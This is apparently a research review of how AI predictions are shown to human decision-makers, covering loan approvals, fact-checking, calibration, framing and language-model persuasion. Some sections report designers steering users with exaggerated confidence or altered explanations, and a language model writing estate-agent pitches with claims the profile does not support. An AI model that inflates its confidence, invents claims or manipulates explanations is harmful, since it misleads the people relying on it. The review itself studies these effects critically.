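The yes/no signal with a cut at 50%, which the theory recommends, beat the raw score by four percentage points and no AI by six. The raw score did not significantly improve on no AI. Specialists were also about 7% faster with the yes/no signal than with the raw score, or about three seconds per application.

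A Bayesian with the AI's score would have been right 82% of the time. Dreyfuss and Hoong state in their introduction that their signal closed 40% of the gap between the raw score and this benchmark, but the accuracy figures imply about a third. The signal's advantage over the raw score also shrinks to 2.9 points, with a standard error of 1.4, when they control for which applications each specialist saw. So the evidence that the signal helped is reasonably good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

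The specialists' reported beliefs suggest why the yes/no signal helped. Most specialists approved applicants when they put the chance of repayment above 50% and refused them when they put it below, so their mistakes came mainly from their beliefs rather than the final choice. With the raw score, they gave their own reading of the application more weight than a Bayesian would. With the yes/no signal set at 50%, they tended to follow the AI as long as their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%. Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants they would otherwise have refused.

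The signal may also have helped because of its wording. Unlike a percentage, "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50" sounds like advice to approve. The signals at 30% and 70% used the same words and helped much less, so the word "yes" alone cannot explain the result. But "yes" matched the right decision only at 50%, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of pooling from that of a clear recommendation.

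Not all the specialists wanted the signal that worked best. When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered them a choice, 69 picked the raw score, 45 a yes/no signal and 35 no AI. Many said their ideal cutoff was above 50%. Letting users design their own display would therefore not be a reliable substitute for testing.

### What the specialists could not add

The AI had access to everything in the application, and once its score was known, the specialists' own estimates did not help to predict repayment. A Bayesian would therefore decide just as well with only a yes/no signal at 50%, because the rest of the score could not change her decision. An officer who had interviewed the applicant would do worse with only the signal. Bad news from the interview might be a good reason to refuse someone with a score of 51% but not someone with a score of 95%, and she couldn't distinguish the two from the signal alone.

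The results also imply that the AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, eight percentage points more than the specialists with their best signal. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that a person must make the final decision, because American lenders face legal risks if they cannot explain a refusal. Their signal reduces the accuracy lost by having a person decide, but does not eliminate the loss.

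Dreyfuss and Hoong also estimate the effect of choosing a separate cut for each specialist. They use a statistical model to infer how each person responds to each kind of signal, filling in gaps with data from similar people. The model assigns 55% of the specialists to a cut at 50%, 30% to one at 70% and 15% to one at 30%. From the first experiment's data, they predict a further gain of 2.5 percentage points, which they were still testing on people when they wrote the July 2025 version of the paper. Ten decisions per condition give little information about one person. Someone whose true accuracy is 74% will often get anything from six to nine of them right, so the estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions about similar people.

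### Measuring accuracy directly

Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory covers many biases but considers only how to divide up the score. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) also lets the designer take some decisions away from people. It measures how often people are right rather than modelling how they think.

The central quantity is V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly when the AI tells her that the probability of "true" is x. V plays the role of the payoff graph in Bayesian persuasion, except that it comes from data. A designer who knows V can calculate how any display of the AI's probabilities affects how often users are right. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, one with an AI probability of 0.4 and the other with 0.8. If he pools them, users see 0.6 for both and are right with probability V(0.6). If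 he shows them separately, users are right with probability (V(0.4) + V(0.8))/2. When V is convex, users are right at least as often with separate probabilities, so he should show every probability as it is. The AI's accuracy limits how far he can spread people's beliefs, because he can pool its predictions but cannot make them more informative.

If the designer can also automate decisions, he compares V(x) with the larger of x and 1 − x, which is how often the AI would be right by itself. He automates the case if the AI would do better and otherwise leaves it to a person.

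This calculation requires V to stay the same when the designer changes the display. A person who sees 70% must be right equally often whether the AI's prediction was exactly 70% or the display has pooled predictions of 50% and 90%. The wording must not affect V either. De Clippel and Zhang similarly assumed that a receiver's felt belief depends only on the Bayesian posterior. The requirement holds for Bayesian and Grether receivers whose own evidence is independent of the AI's, given the truth. It still holds if they investigate less when the AI is more certain, as long as their effort depends only on x.

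It can fail when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the extreme case where she knows exactly what the AI knows, a prediction of 50% means neither can tell which answer is right, and she is right half the time. But if the display shows 50% because it has pooled predictions of 0% and 100%, she already knows the answer and is always right.

### A test with fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements drawn from Wikipedia, some of which annotators had made false. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match how often statements were true. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probability estimates.

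In July 2024, 1,501 people each checked 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each one. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone at 73.3%, but people and the AI were right on different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. The estimated V was close to convex.

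These estimates imply that the AI should decide the cases in which it is confident and leave the rest to people, who should see its exact probability. In September 2024, the researchers tested this design and four others on 2,000 new participants. Each participant checked eight statements under each design.

| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
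| People decide everything and see no AI prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| The AI decides when confident; people see only an average for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident; people see the exact probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

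All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the result. Much of the agreement in the last two rows is automatic, because the AI decided over half of the statements in those designs, and both the predictions and the results use its expected accuracy for those statements. The third row repeats the first stage, so its gap of 1.2 points reflects differences between the two groups or procedures and does not test the assumption.

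The design with three probabilities is the better test, because people saw numbers that differed from the AI's predictions for most statements. The system displayed 24%, 57% or 81%, and the method predicted that people's accuracy would be 73%, 64% and 79%, respectively. People achieved 73% when shown 24%, and 78% when shown 81%. A simpler method, which assumes that people judge each statement equally well whatever the AI displays, would have predicted 61% and 74% for these two groups.

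The method underestimated how well people did without an AI prediction. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people, which violates the assumption about V. The violation was small here, perhaps because people's unaided judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's.

Choosing which statements to give people mattered much more than helping people with them. Once the AI decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A statistical model that combined participants' own estimates with the AI's reached 75.3%, hardly more than the best design, so asking people for their opinions first would have gained little. The researchers estimated that tailoring the designs to groups, such as more and less overconfident participants,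 would have added at most half a point.

Better AI leaves less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues kept the V they had measured in 2024 and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best division of work would assign people 13.9% of the statements and raise accuracy to 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would be only 83.0%.

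No participants worked with Sol, so these are predictions, and they probably need more caution than the earlier ones. A model that searches the web finds much of what a participant would find, so their evidence overlaps more, which is when V can change. The statements that are still difficult for Sol may also be harder for people than those that were difficult for GPT-4o.

### Why the two studies disagree about disclosure

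Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing the exact probability for any case that a person decides, whereas Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists did better with a yes or no. The most important difference is probably what the people knew. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers could search for evidence that the AI lacked, and a precise probability helped them decide how much evidence they needed to overrule it. The loan specialists had no such evidence, so the best they could do was follow the AI.

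Agarwal and colleagues find in their data that if the designer wanted fact-checkers to agree with the AI, the best display would be a yes/no signal with a cut at about 52%. For someone with no information beyond the AI's, agreeing with it and being right are nearly the same aim, but they differ in how much each case counts. Following the AI rather than going against it raises her chance of being right by only two percentage points at a score of 51%, but by 90 at 95%. A measure of agreement counts both cases equally, so it may favour a yes/no signal even where accuracy does not.

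Dreyfuss and Hoong object that the assumption about V generally fails when the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's, as it did in their experiment. V might then look convex and still be a wrong guide to pooling. The displays also differed, since the fact-checkers always saw percentages, even in the design with three categories, while the specialists saw the word "yes" or "no". The fact-checking study did not include a two-way signal, so the two experiments do not directly contradict each other.

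A designer should therefore find out whether users know anything useful that the AI does not. If they do, the exact probability is the safer choice. If they don't, and they still have to make the decision, a yes/no signal with the right cutoff may help them more. An experiment that gave the same loan specialists some applications with interview notes and some without would test this explanation. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running experiments in which people have private information of this kind.

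### Exaggerated confidence

If users give an AI's predictions too little weight, a designer might exaggerate the predictions to compensate. Suppose a user starts at even odds and under-infers with b = 0.5, so her updated odds are the square root of the odds displayed. Showing her the AI's actual prediction of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, moves her only to 67%. To bring her to 80%, the designer has to display 94%, or odds of 16 to 1.

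In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) trained a model on past interactions to predict how people would use AI advice, then used its predictions to choose which confidence level to display. The altered confidence levels improved people's final judgments in several tasks, even though the original ones had been well calibrated.

The benefit may not last. Once the user in the example notices that predictions of 94% come true only 80% of the time, she will read 94% as 80%. If she still under-infers, her own estimate will fall back to 67%. She may also start to doubt the other figures on the screen.

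Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, in their fact-checking task, a designer who expected people to take the figures at face value would show 100% whenever the AI's probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was at most 32%. The designer would expect 74.7% accuracy, compared with 73.5% from showing the AI's actual probabilities. Once people had learned what the altered figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly worse than with the actual probabilities, because people could no longer tell a prediction of 76% from one of 99%.

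Exaggeration works only if the receiver doesn't know the signalling rule. If the designer announced that "94%" meant 80%, people would read it as 80%. A yes/no signal can work even when the rule is known. Dreyfuss and Hoong told their specialists where the cutoff was and how often the signal was right, and the signal still improved their decisions. It does withhold information, and a designer who chooses the cutoff so that people will follow the advice is still steering them. But the message is true, so people who learn more about the rule won't find that they were lied to.

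The case for honesty is therefore partly practical. A small gain in accuracy from false figures is worth little if it disappears as users gain experience, and users who have learned to discount an AI's confidence may also discount an urgent and accurate warning. Designers are most tempted to exaggerate when people use a system only once or never learn the outcome, because those users can't learn to correct for it. But those users are also the least protected if the designer's aims differ from their own.

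### When an accurate percentage misleads

Calibrated figures can also mislead users who have none of the biases described so far. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez consider a decision-maker who combines the AI's confidence with her own. They call her rational if an increase in either confidence never makes her less willing to act. This is a weaker condition than being an expected-utility receiver, since she may not know how often each combination of confidence levels turns out to be right.

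In the following example, a doctor has 900 patients and wants to treat those who are ill and nobody else. Treating a healthy patient is as bad as failing to treat an ill one.

| The doctor's own confidence that the patient is ill | The AI shows 40% | The AI shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 60 of 100 are ill | 80 of 200 are ill |
| Higher | 60 of 200 are ill | 280 of 400 are ill |

The AI is perfectly calibrated across all patients. Of the 300 patients at 40%, 120 are ill, and of the 600 at 60%, 360 are. The doctor's confidence is informative too, because illness is more common in the bottom row than in the top one. But the AI's figures are wrong within each row, and in the top row, patients for whom it shows 60% are ill less often than those for whom it shows 40%.

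The best decisions would be right for 600 patients, but they require the doctor to treat patients in the top row when the AI shows 40% and not when it shows 60%. A doctor who is rational in Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's sense would never do this. Her best option is to treat only when both she and the AI are more confident, which is right for 580 patients. A Bayesian who had the table would follow the better rule without difficulty, so the problem is that a sensible user is unlikely to discover it from experience.

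The remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the system would show 60% and 40% in the top row, instead of 40% and 60%, and would show 30% and 70% in the bottom row. These figures are still true, and the doctor can now follow the natural rule of treating whenever the figure is above 50% and be right for 600 patients.

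Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the remedy works in general. They call the AI's confidence *human-aligned* if the true probability never falls when both the AI's confidence and the person's stay the same or rise. Multicalibration achieves this. If alignment holds only approximately, with violations of at most α for most cases, some sensible rule still comes within 2.5α of the best possible accuracy, counting a correct decision as 1 and a mistake as 0.

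The system has to know how confident the doctor is before it can choose a figure, so she has to report her own judgment first. The new figure already takes that judgment into account. If she sees 60% for a patient she had doubts about and lowers it because of those doubts, she counts her own evidence twice and may wrongly leave the patient untreated. Users would need to know that the figure includes their own opinion, because most people would not read an AI's confidence that way.

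Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked their theory against data from four tasks in which a classifier had helped people decide. People made better decisions in the tasks where the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a later experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), they and Eleni Straitouri varied alignment within a single online card game. Players did better when alignment was higher, and multicalibrating the AI's confidence to theirs improved both alignment and results. This is stronger evidence, although a card game with simple odds differs greatly from a medical diagnosis.

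### Steering people through explanations

Many AI systems also explain their predictions, for example by highlighting the words or facts that influenced them most. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) shows that a designer can use these explanations to steer people. Li and Yin trained a model to predict how a person's decision depends on the AI's recommendation and its explanation. They then altered the explanations to raise the predicted chance that people would make the decision the designer wanted. HAIDNet also used a learned model of the receiver, but to choose the signalling rule rather than the explanations.

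The altered explanations moved people's decisions towards the target in several tasks, whether the aim was to help people decide well or to mislead them. People often noticed nothing unusual about the explanations. A designer who can correct users' mistakes in this way can also exploit them, and the users may not be able to tell which the designer is doing.

Altered explanations are also harder to detect than exaggerated confidence. Anyone with enough records can check a displayed confidence of 94% by counting how often such predictions come true. Outcomes alone are not enough to check an explanation, because it describes how the AI reached its prediction. Checking that requires access to the model, which users rarely have.

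## Signals in ordinary language and simulated receivers

A tag such as R is useful to a Bayesian shopper because she knows how often it appears on good and bad products. If a chatbot tells her "customers keep coming back for this one", she has no such figures. The retailer could run the chatbot thousands of times on products of known quality and publish the results. But the chatbot rarely writes the same sentence twice, so the retailer would have to sort its messages into kinds before counting them.

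The shopper also has to sort the chatbot's messages into types, and her estimate of a product's quality depends on how she sorts them. Suppose the chatbot is enthusiastic about 90% of good products and 45% of bad ones, and both enthusiastic and specific about 60% of good products and 15% of bad ones. Two shoppers start with a prior of 0.4 that a product is good, receive a message that is both enthusiastic and specific, and apply Bayes' rule correctly. The one who notices only the enthusiasm puts the probability that the product is good at 57%, while the one who also notices the detail puts it at 73%.

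Wording can also change beliefs without carrying any information. "Nine in ten customers keep it" and "one in ten customers sends it back" report the same fact. If the retailer uses the first version for every product with that return rate, this wording is no evidence about any of them, but it may still make the shopper more confident.

### Framing as a change of prior

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds this effect to Bayesian persuasion. In its model, a *framing* is any text that accompanies the signal, such as a slogan or a product description. Each framing replaces the receiver's prior with a belief, which she then updates on the signal by Bayes' rule. The sender commits to both the framing and the signalling rule. The model assumes that the sender can look up the belief any framing would produce, perhaps with a small error, in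 a *framing-to-belief oracle*, but it does not explain how words produce beliefs.

In the running example, let m be the probability the receiver assigns to X after reading the framing. She follows R as long as q is at most m/(1 − m). The true share of good products is still 0.4.

| Her belief m after the framing | Highest q at which she follows R | How often she chooses X | How often she is right |
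|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 54% | 72% | 68% |
| 0.40 | 67% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.45 | 82% | 89% | 51% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

A framing can raise all of a Bayesian's beliefs at once, whereas a signal can only spread them around the prior. Moving m from 0.40 to 0.45 helps the retailer as much as the base-rate neglect did in the earlier example. If m reaches 0.50, the retailer no longer needs an informative signal.

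The sender may control the words but not the rule, which a regulator might have fixed. Small changes in belief can then have large effects. With q fixed at 70%, a shopper with the true prior never buys, but a framing that raises m to 0.412 increases sales to 82%. Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps are typical when some signal can occur in every state. They also prove that finding the best framing for a fixed rule is NP-hard, even with a perfect oracle and words that can produce any belief. The same framing has to work with every signal, and wording that raises the sender's payoff after one signal may lower it after another.

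If the sender chooses both, his best payoff changes smoothly with m. Dütting and colleagues give a faster approximate method, but it assumes that the receiver will follow advice that is slightly bad for her. Errors in the oracle can still hurt the sender despite the smooth payoff. If the oracle gives 0.45 and the true figure is 0.44, a retailer who sets q at 82% sells nothing. As with other receivers, he needs a margin, and setting q at 78% would sell to 87% of shoppers.

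The model covers only framings that change beliefs. Its leading example is a 1981 study by Tversky and Kahneman, which found that people chose differently between two programmes against a disease when the wording of the outcomes changed. That example would fall outside the model, because the problem states the odds in full and the usual explanation is that the wording shifts the reference point. The effect of the word "buy" on a loss-averse shopper would also fall outside it.

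### A pitch written and tested by a language model

To use the method, a designer needs a substitute for the oracle. Dütting and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy wrote a description of an estate agent called Jeremy for a particular buyer, another estimated what the buyer would then believe about the houses Jeremy shows, and a third scored the description for accuracy. A solver then computed the best signalling rule for those beliefs, and the first copy used the resulting score to revise its description.

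For Henry, a single man who loves the outdoors, the agent's expected payoff was 0.28 with no framing, 0.30 with Jeremy's ordinary profile and 0.40 with the best description. No belief could have raised it above 0.41. For Lilly, who has three children and a dog, the best description raised the agent's expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.42.

These descriptions included claims that Jeremy's profile does not support. Henry read that Jeremy specialises in homes for outdoor enthusiasts, and Lilly read that he has spent eight years helping families find homes in the suburbs. The profile lists only eight years as an estate agent, a family, a dog and a liking for hiking. If these claims help persuade buyers, the gain does not measure the effect of framing alone.

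The payoffs also come from a language model's estimates of belief. To check these estimates, Dütting and colleagues asked 50 Americans to read a buyer's profile and a description of Jeremy, then estimate the probabilities the buyer would assign to four types of house. The better description moved their answers in the predicted direction, but by less than it moved the model's, and their answers varied more. A signalling rule designed for the model's beliefs could therefore rely on larger changes in belief than real buyers would make. Because the participants predicted someone else's beliefs and did not report their own or make a choice, the study does not show that the descriptions would sell houses.

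### Stating the rule inside the message

A sender who has not published his error rates could state them in the conversation. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had language models do this in a single message. In it, the sender describes the possible states, says how honest he is, reports what he has observed, and explains why the receiver should accept. A car dealer might say that if the car were bad, there would be an 80% chance that he was lying. If he always calls a good car good, this is a signalling rule with q at 80%.

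Nothing makes the sender follow the rule he announces. In the running example, suppose the retailer says that he calls only one in ten bad products good, and then calls this product good. If the shopper believes him, her posterior probability that it is good is 0.87. But if he calls every product good, the true probability is still 0.4. His message is cheap talk about the rule as well as the state, and its effect on her belief depends on t, the probability she gives to his following the rule. He et al. accept that their method is a rhetorical tactic for a single exchange, with no check on the sender.

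The study compared two variants with two baselines. The *semi-formal* variant mixes calculations with explanation, while the *fully natural* one makes the same argument without formal calculations. One baseline was only an instruction to persuade, and a stronger one added other techniques, such as logical appeals or ideas from game theory. Eight models acted as senders and five as receivers, in everyday scenarios such as persuading a neighbour to try vertical farming. An attempt counted as a success if the receiver accepted, whether or not accepting was good for her.

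| What the sender knew | Semi-formal | Fully natural | Simple baseline | Stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian variants also had the prior, payoffs and rule | 82% | 77% | 59% | 60% |
| Everyone had only the scenario | 82% | 92% | 79% | 80% |

The first row overstates the benefit because the baseline senders lacked the numbers that the Bayesian senders had. In the second row, where all senders had the same facts, the semi-formal variant gained only two or three points, while the fully natural one gained 12 or 13.

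The stated rule contributed little even in the first setting. He and colleagues removed parts of the messages written by DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model. Removing the rule lowered success from 98% to 95% for the semi-formal messages and from 83% to 78% for the fully natural ones. Removing the posterior and the payoffs from the semi-formal messages lowered it more, to 88%.

The scenarios were also not very demanding. In the farming example, the neighbour should accept if he is at least 83% sure that the method will work. The prior is 80%, and the rule raises it to 93% after a favourable message. A conservative receiver with χ = 0.3 would reach 89% and also accept. The sender could have made favourable messages much less reliable before a Bayesian refused, so this scenario is a weak test of whether a receiver is Bayesian.

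### What human judges preferred

All of those receivers were language models. In the human part of the study, 25 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research compared pairs of dialogues for the same scenario and chose the better one on persuasiveness, emotional resonance, credibility, logic and fluency. They were judging persuasion aimed at someone else, so their votes do not measure how often people would accept.

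He and colleagues report 398 votes for the two Bayesian variants and 227 for the baselines. But one of the five pairings set the Bayesian variants against each other, so every vote there went to a Bayesian variant. If each pairing received the same number of votes, leaving that one out gives about 273 to 227, or 55% for the Bayesian variants, a much weaker preference than the headline figure of 63%.

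The semi-formal messages received the most votes for persuasiveness, credibility and logic, while the fully natural ones received the most for emotional resonance. Several volunteers said they had not checked the calculations closely, but that the numbers made the argument look reasonable. One compared it to "a teacher working through a problem on the blackboard". For such readers, a Bayesian calculation works partly as a framing, and would have the same appeal if the numbers were wrong.

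### Hotel reviews and real decisions

Apel, Erev and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games*, studied people acting on written reviews in a repeated game. In each round, an expert sees several scored reviews of a hotel and sends one to a decision-maker, who chooses whether to take the hotel. If she takes it, her payoff is a random draw from the scores, which only the expert can see. The expert gains whenever she takes the hotel.

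Every review is genuine, so the expert can mislead only by choosing which one to send. If a good hotel has six glowing reviews and one bad one, and a poor hotel has the reverse, an expert who always sends the best review sends a glowing one for both. The decision-maker therefore has to judge the expert's habits as well as the text. Behaviour differed substantially when the expert sent a review's numerical score instead of its words, so results from experiments with numbers may not hold for experiments with sentences.

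Apel and colleagues then used the start of each interaction to predict the decision-maker's later choices. Models that followed the sequence of play did particularly well when they used text features defined by hand. This suggests that both the words and the history of play help predict choices.

People's responses to a new signalling rule are harder to predict, because nobody has yet responded to it. In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, Shapira, Apel and colleagues (2023) collected about 87,000 decisions by people playing against automated experts. They trained models on decisions made against some experts and tested them on decisions made against others. Adding simulated decision-makers to the training data raised accuracy by 7.1% in the hardest 15% of cases.

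In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) found that models trained only on language models' choices in the hotel game predicted human choices well, and could even outperform models trained on human data. This is the best evidence here that simulated receivers can be useful. But simulated choices can be good training data even if no simulated player behaves like any particular person, and testing the predictions still required real human choices.

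### Are language models too Bayesian?

A language model used as a receiver may reason better than the person it replaces, which is a problem for the simulation. *Who is More Bayesian* gave versions of ChatGPT the same ball-drawing tasks that people had done in earlier experiments. The tasks were to choose which of two cages the balls more likely came from, or to report a probability. The human data on choices came from 257 students in California and 79 in Wisconsin.

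The study measures *efficiency*, a decision-maker's chance of being right divided by a perfect Bayesian's. People's efficiency was above 96%. GPT-3.5 was 12.1% less efficient than people when choosing between the cages and 21.9% less efficient when reporting probabilities. GPT-4 was about as efficient as people, and GPT-4o was 1% and 3.5% more efficient than people on the two tasks. The later o1 model scored close to 100% in a limited test. GPT-3.5's written answers often ignored the prior, while GPT-4 generally used the right formula but made algebra mistakes.

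The efficiency measure gives little weight to errors when the two options are nearly equal, so people's 96% efficiency does not mean they are almost Bayesian. A quantal-response receiver with β = 10 is at least 95% efficient at every posterior, yet her errors halve the retailer's sales under the baseline rule. A sender who tests his rule on a near-perfect Bayesian model would miss this loss.

People also varied more than the newer models did. Some people overweighted the sample and others the prior, while successive versions of ChatGPT became more uniform. Dütting and colleagues also found less variation in GPT-4o-mini's estimates than in people's. A retailer who must choose one rule for many shoppers needs to know how much shoppers vary as well as how they respond on average.

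Instructions can greatly change how a simulated receiver behaves. In the first setting of He and colleagues' study, GPT-5 accepted 4% of the appeals DeepSeek-V3.1 made using the simple baseline when the prompt explained Bayesian persuasion, and 61% when it did not, with the same scenarios and payoffs. A designer could get almost any acceptance rate between these two by mixing the prompts, and so needs human data to choose the right mixture.

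Human approval of a simulation is weaker evidence. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, asked 45 people to assess 149 conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to change the opinion of a small Llama model. The judges generally found the direction and size of the receiver's opinion changes reasonable. They did not say how their own opinions would have changed, and people often fail to update in ways they would call reasonable. Cheng and You also cite an earlier study in which models' ratings of persuasiveness correlated poorly with human judgments.

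### Receivers that follow an equation

If a model is too Bayesian by default, a designer can specify how it should depart from Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues do this by putting an updating formula, such as affine distortion or the Grether model, in the prompt. Yu and colleagues' receiver network instead learned its behaviour from human choices.

The test material comes from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, split each transcript into pieces of evidence and rated their strength. Other models then played the court, which saw the evidence in three stages and decided after each whether to convict.

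Without special instructions, the large models were roughly Bayesian. Their beliefs rose with the strength of the evidence and correlated moderately with a Bayesian calculation based on Gemini's ratings. But they convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first, although order makes no difference to a Bayesian who has heard all the evidence. This order effect persisted when the prompt told them to use Bayes' rule.

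Large models also changed their behaviour in the expected direction when the prompt gave them a different formula. The next table shows how often GPT-5 convicted after the first stage.

| Formula in the prompt | Strongest evidence first | Weakest evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 87% | 22% |
| Affine distortion, χ = 0.5 | 26% | 3% |
| Over-inference, b = 2 | 88% | 40% |

These rates do not show that GPT-5 applied the formulas accurately. If the prior is one half, as in most of the study, and the court convicts at even odds, neither distortion should change any verdict. A belief halfway between 0.5 and the Bayesian posterior is above 0.5 exactly when the posterior is, and squaring the odds keeps them on the same side of even. GPT-5 may have required more than even odds, as a real court would. For example, if it convicted only when its belief reached 70%, it would need a Bayesian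 posterior of 90% under the affine rule and about 60% under over-inference. It may instead have read the first formula as a general instruction to be cautious, and the conviction rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Training receivers and persuaders

Small models did not follow the formulas reliably, so Cheng and colleagues trained three of them by reinforcement learning, rewarding each model more the closer its reported belief was to the formula's. Training cut their error by an average of 26.5% on parameter values that the paper describes as outside the training range. But by the ranges the paper reports, about two thirds of the test cases lay inside the training range. The remaining errors averaged between 0.17 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too large for a sender who needs to know whether a receiver's belief is 0.49 or 0.50.

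Training on one formula also carried over poorly to very different ones. Models trained only on the Grether model became much better at Bayes' rule, a special case of it, but all three became worse at motivated updating.

Cheng and colleagues then trained the same three small models as prosecutors, with one version of each facing only Bayesian receivers and another facing a mixture of Bayesian and biased ones. When tested on mixed receivers, the versions trained on the mixture moved beliefs 2.5% to 12% further towards guilt, depending on the model, but they had already practised on those kinds of receiver. The receivers in training and testing were GPT-5-mini with different formulas in its prompt, not people. Two of the three versions trained on the mixture did better even against purely Bayesian receivers, but the third did worse.

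### Comparing the equations with real verdicts

A simulated receiver can match an equation perfectly and still model people poorly, because the equation or its parameters may be wrong. The training reward would be just as high if the equation described nobody. Earlier experiments give reason for concern, including Kovach and colleagues' study of AI advice, in which an extended Grether model predicted people's revised beliefs less accurately than rules with a different form.

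Cheng and colleagues used the Old Bailey records to make one comparison with human decisions. For each of 446 court sessions, they estimated the Grether exponents and a conviction threshold from the verdicts. For ten of these sessions, they then prompted models with either the estimates or a verbal description of the same kind of decision-maker.

| Model | Verdicts matched with the equation | Verdicts matched with the description |
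|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 57% |

The equation did better than the description with five of the seven models tested, by about five to nine points, but not with the two Llama models. Some of this advantage may arise because the equation's numbers summarise verdicts from the same session the model had to predict, while the description gave only the direction of each bias. A match rate of 80% is also hard to judge without knowing how often always predicting the more common verdict would be right.

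Cheng and colleagues treat each session as if a single judge had decided it, but juries gave the verdicts, and a session could have several juries. The estimated exponents may therefore describe a mixture of people rather than how any one person updates. The jurors also heard the witnesses in person, while the models received summaries of a transcript. A stronger test would estimate the exponents from some of a person's decisions and use them to predict that person's other decisions, including some near the person's threshold, where the choice of receiver model matters most to a sender.
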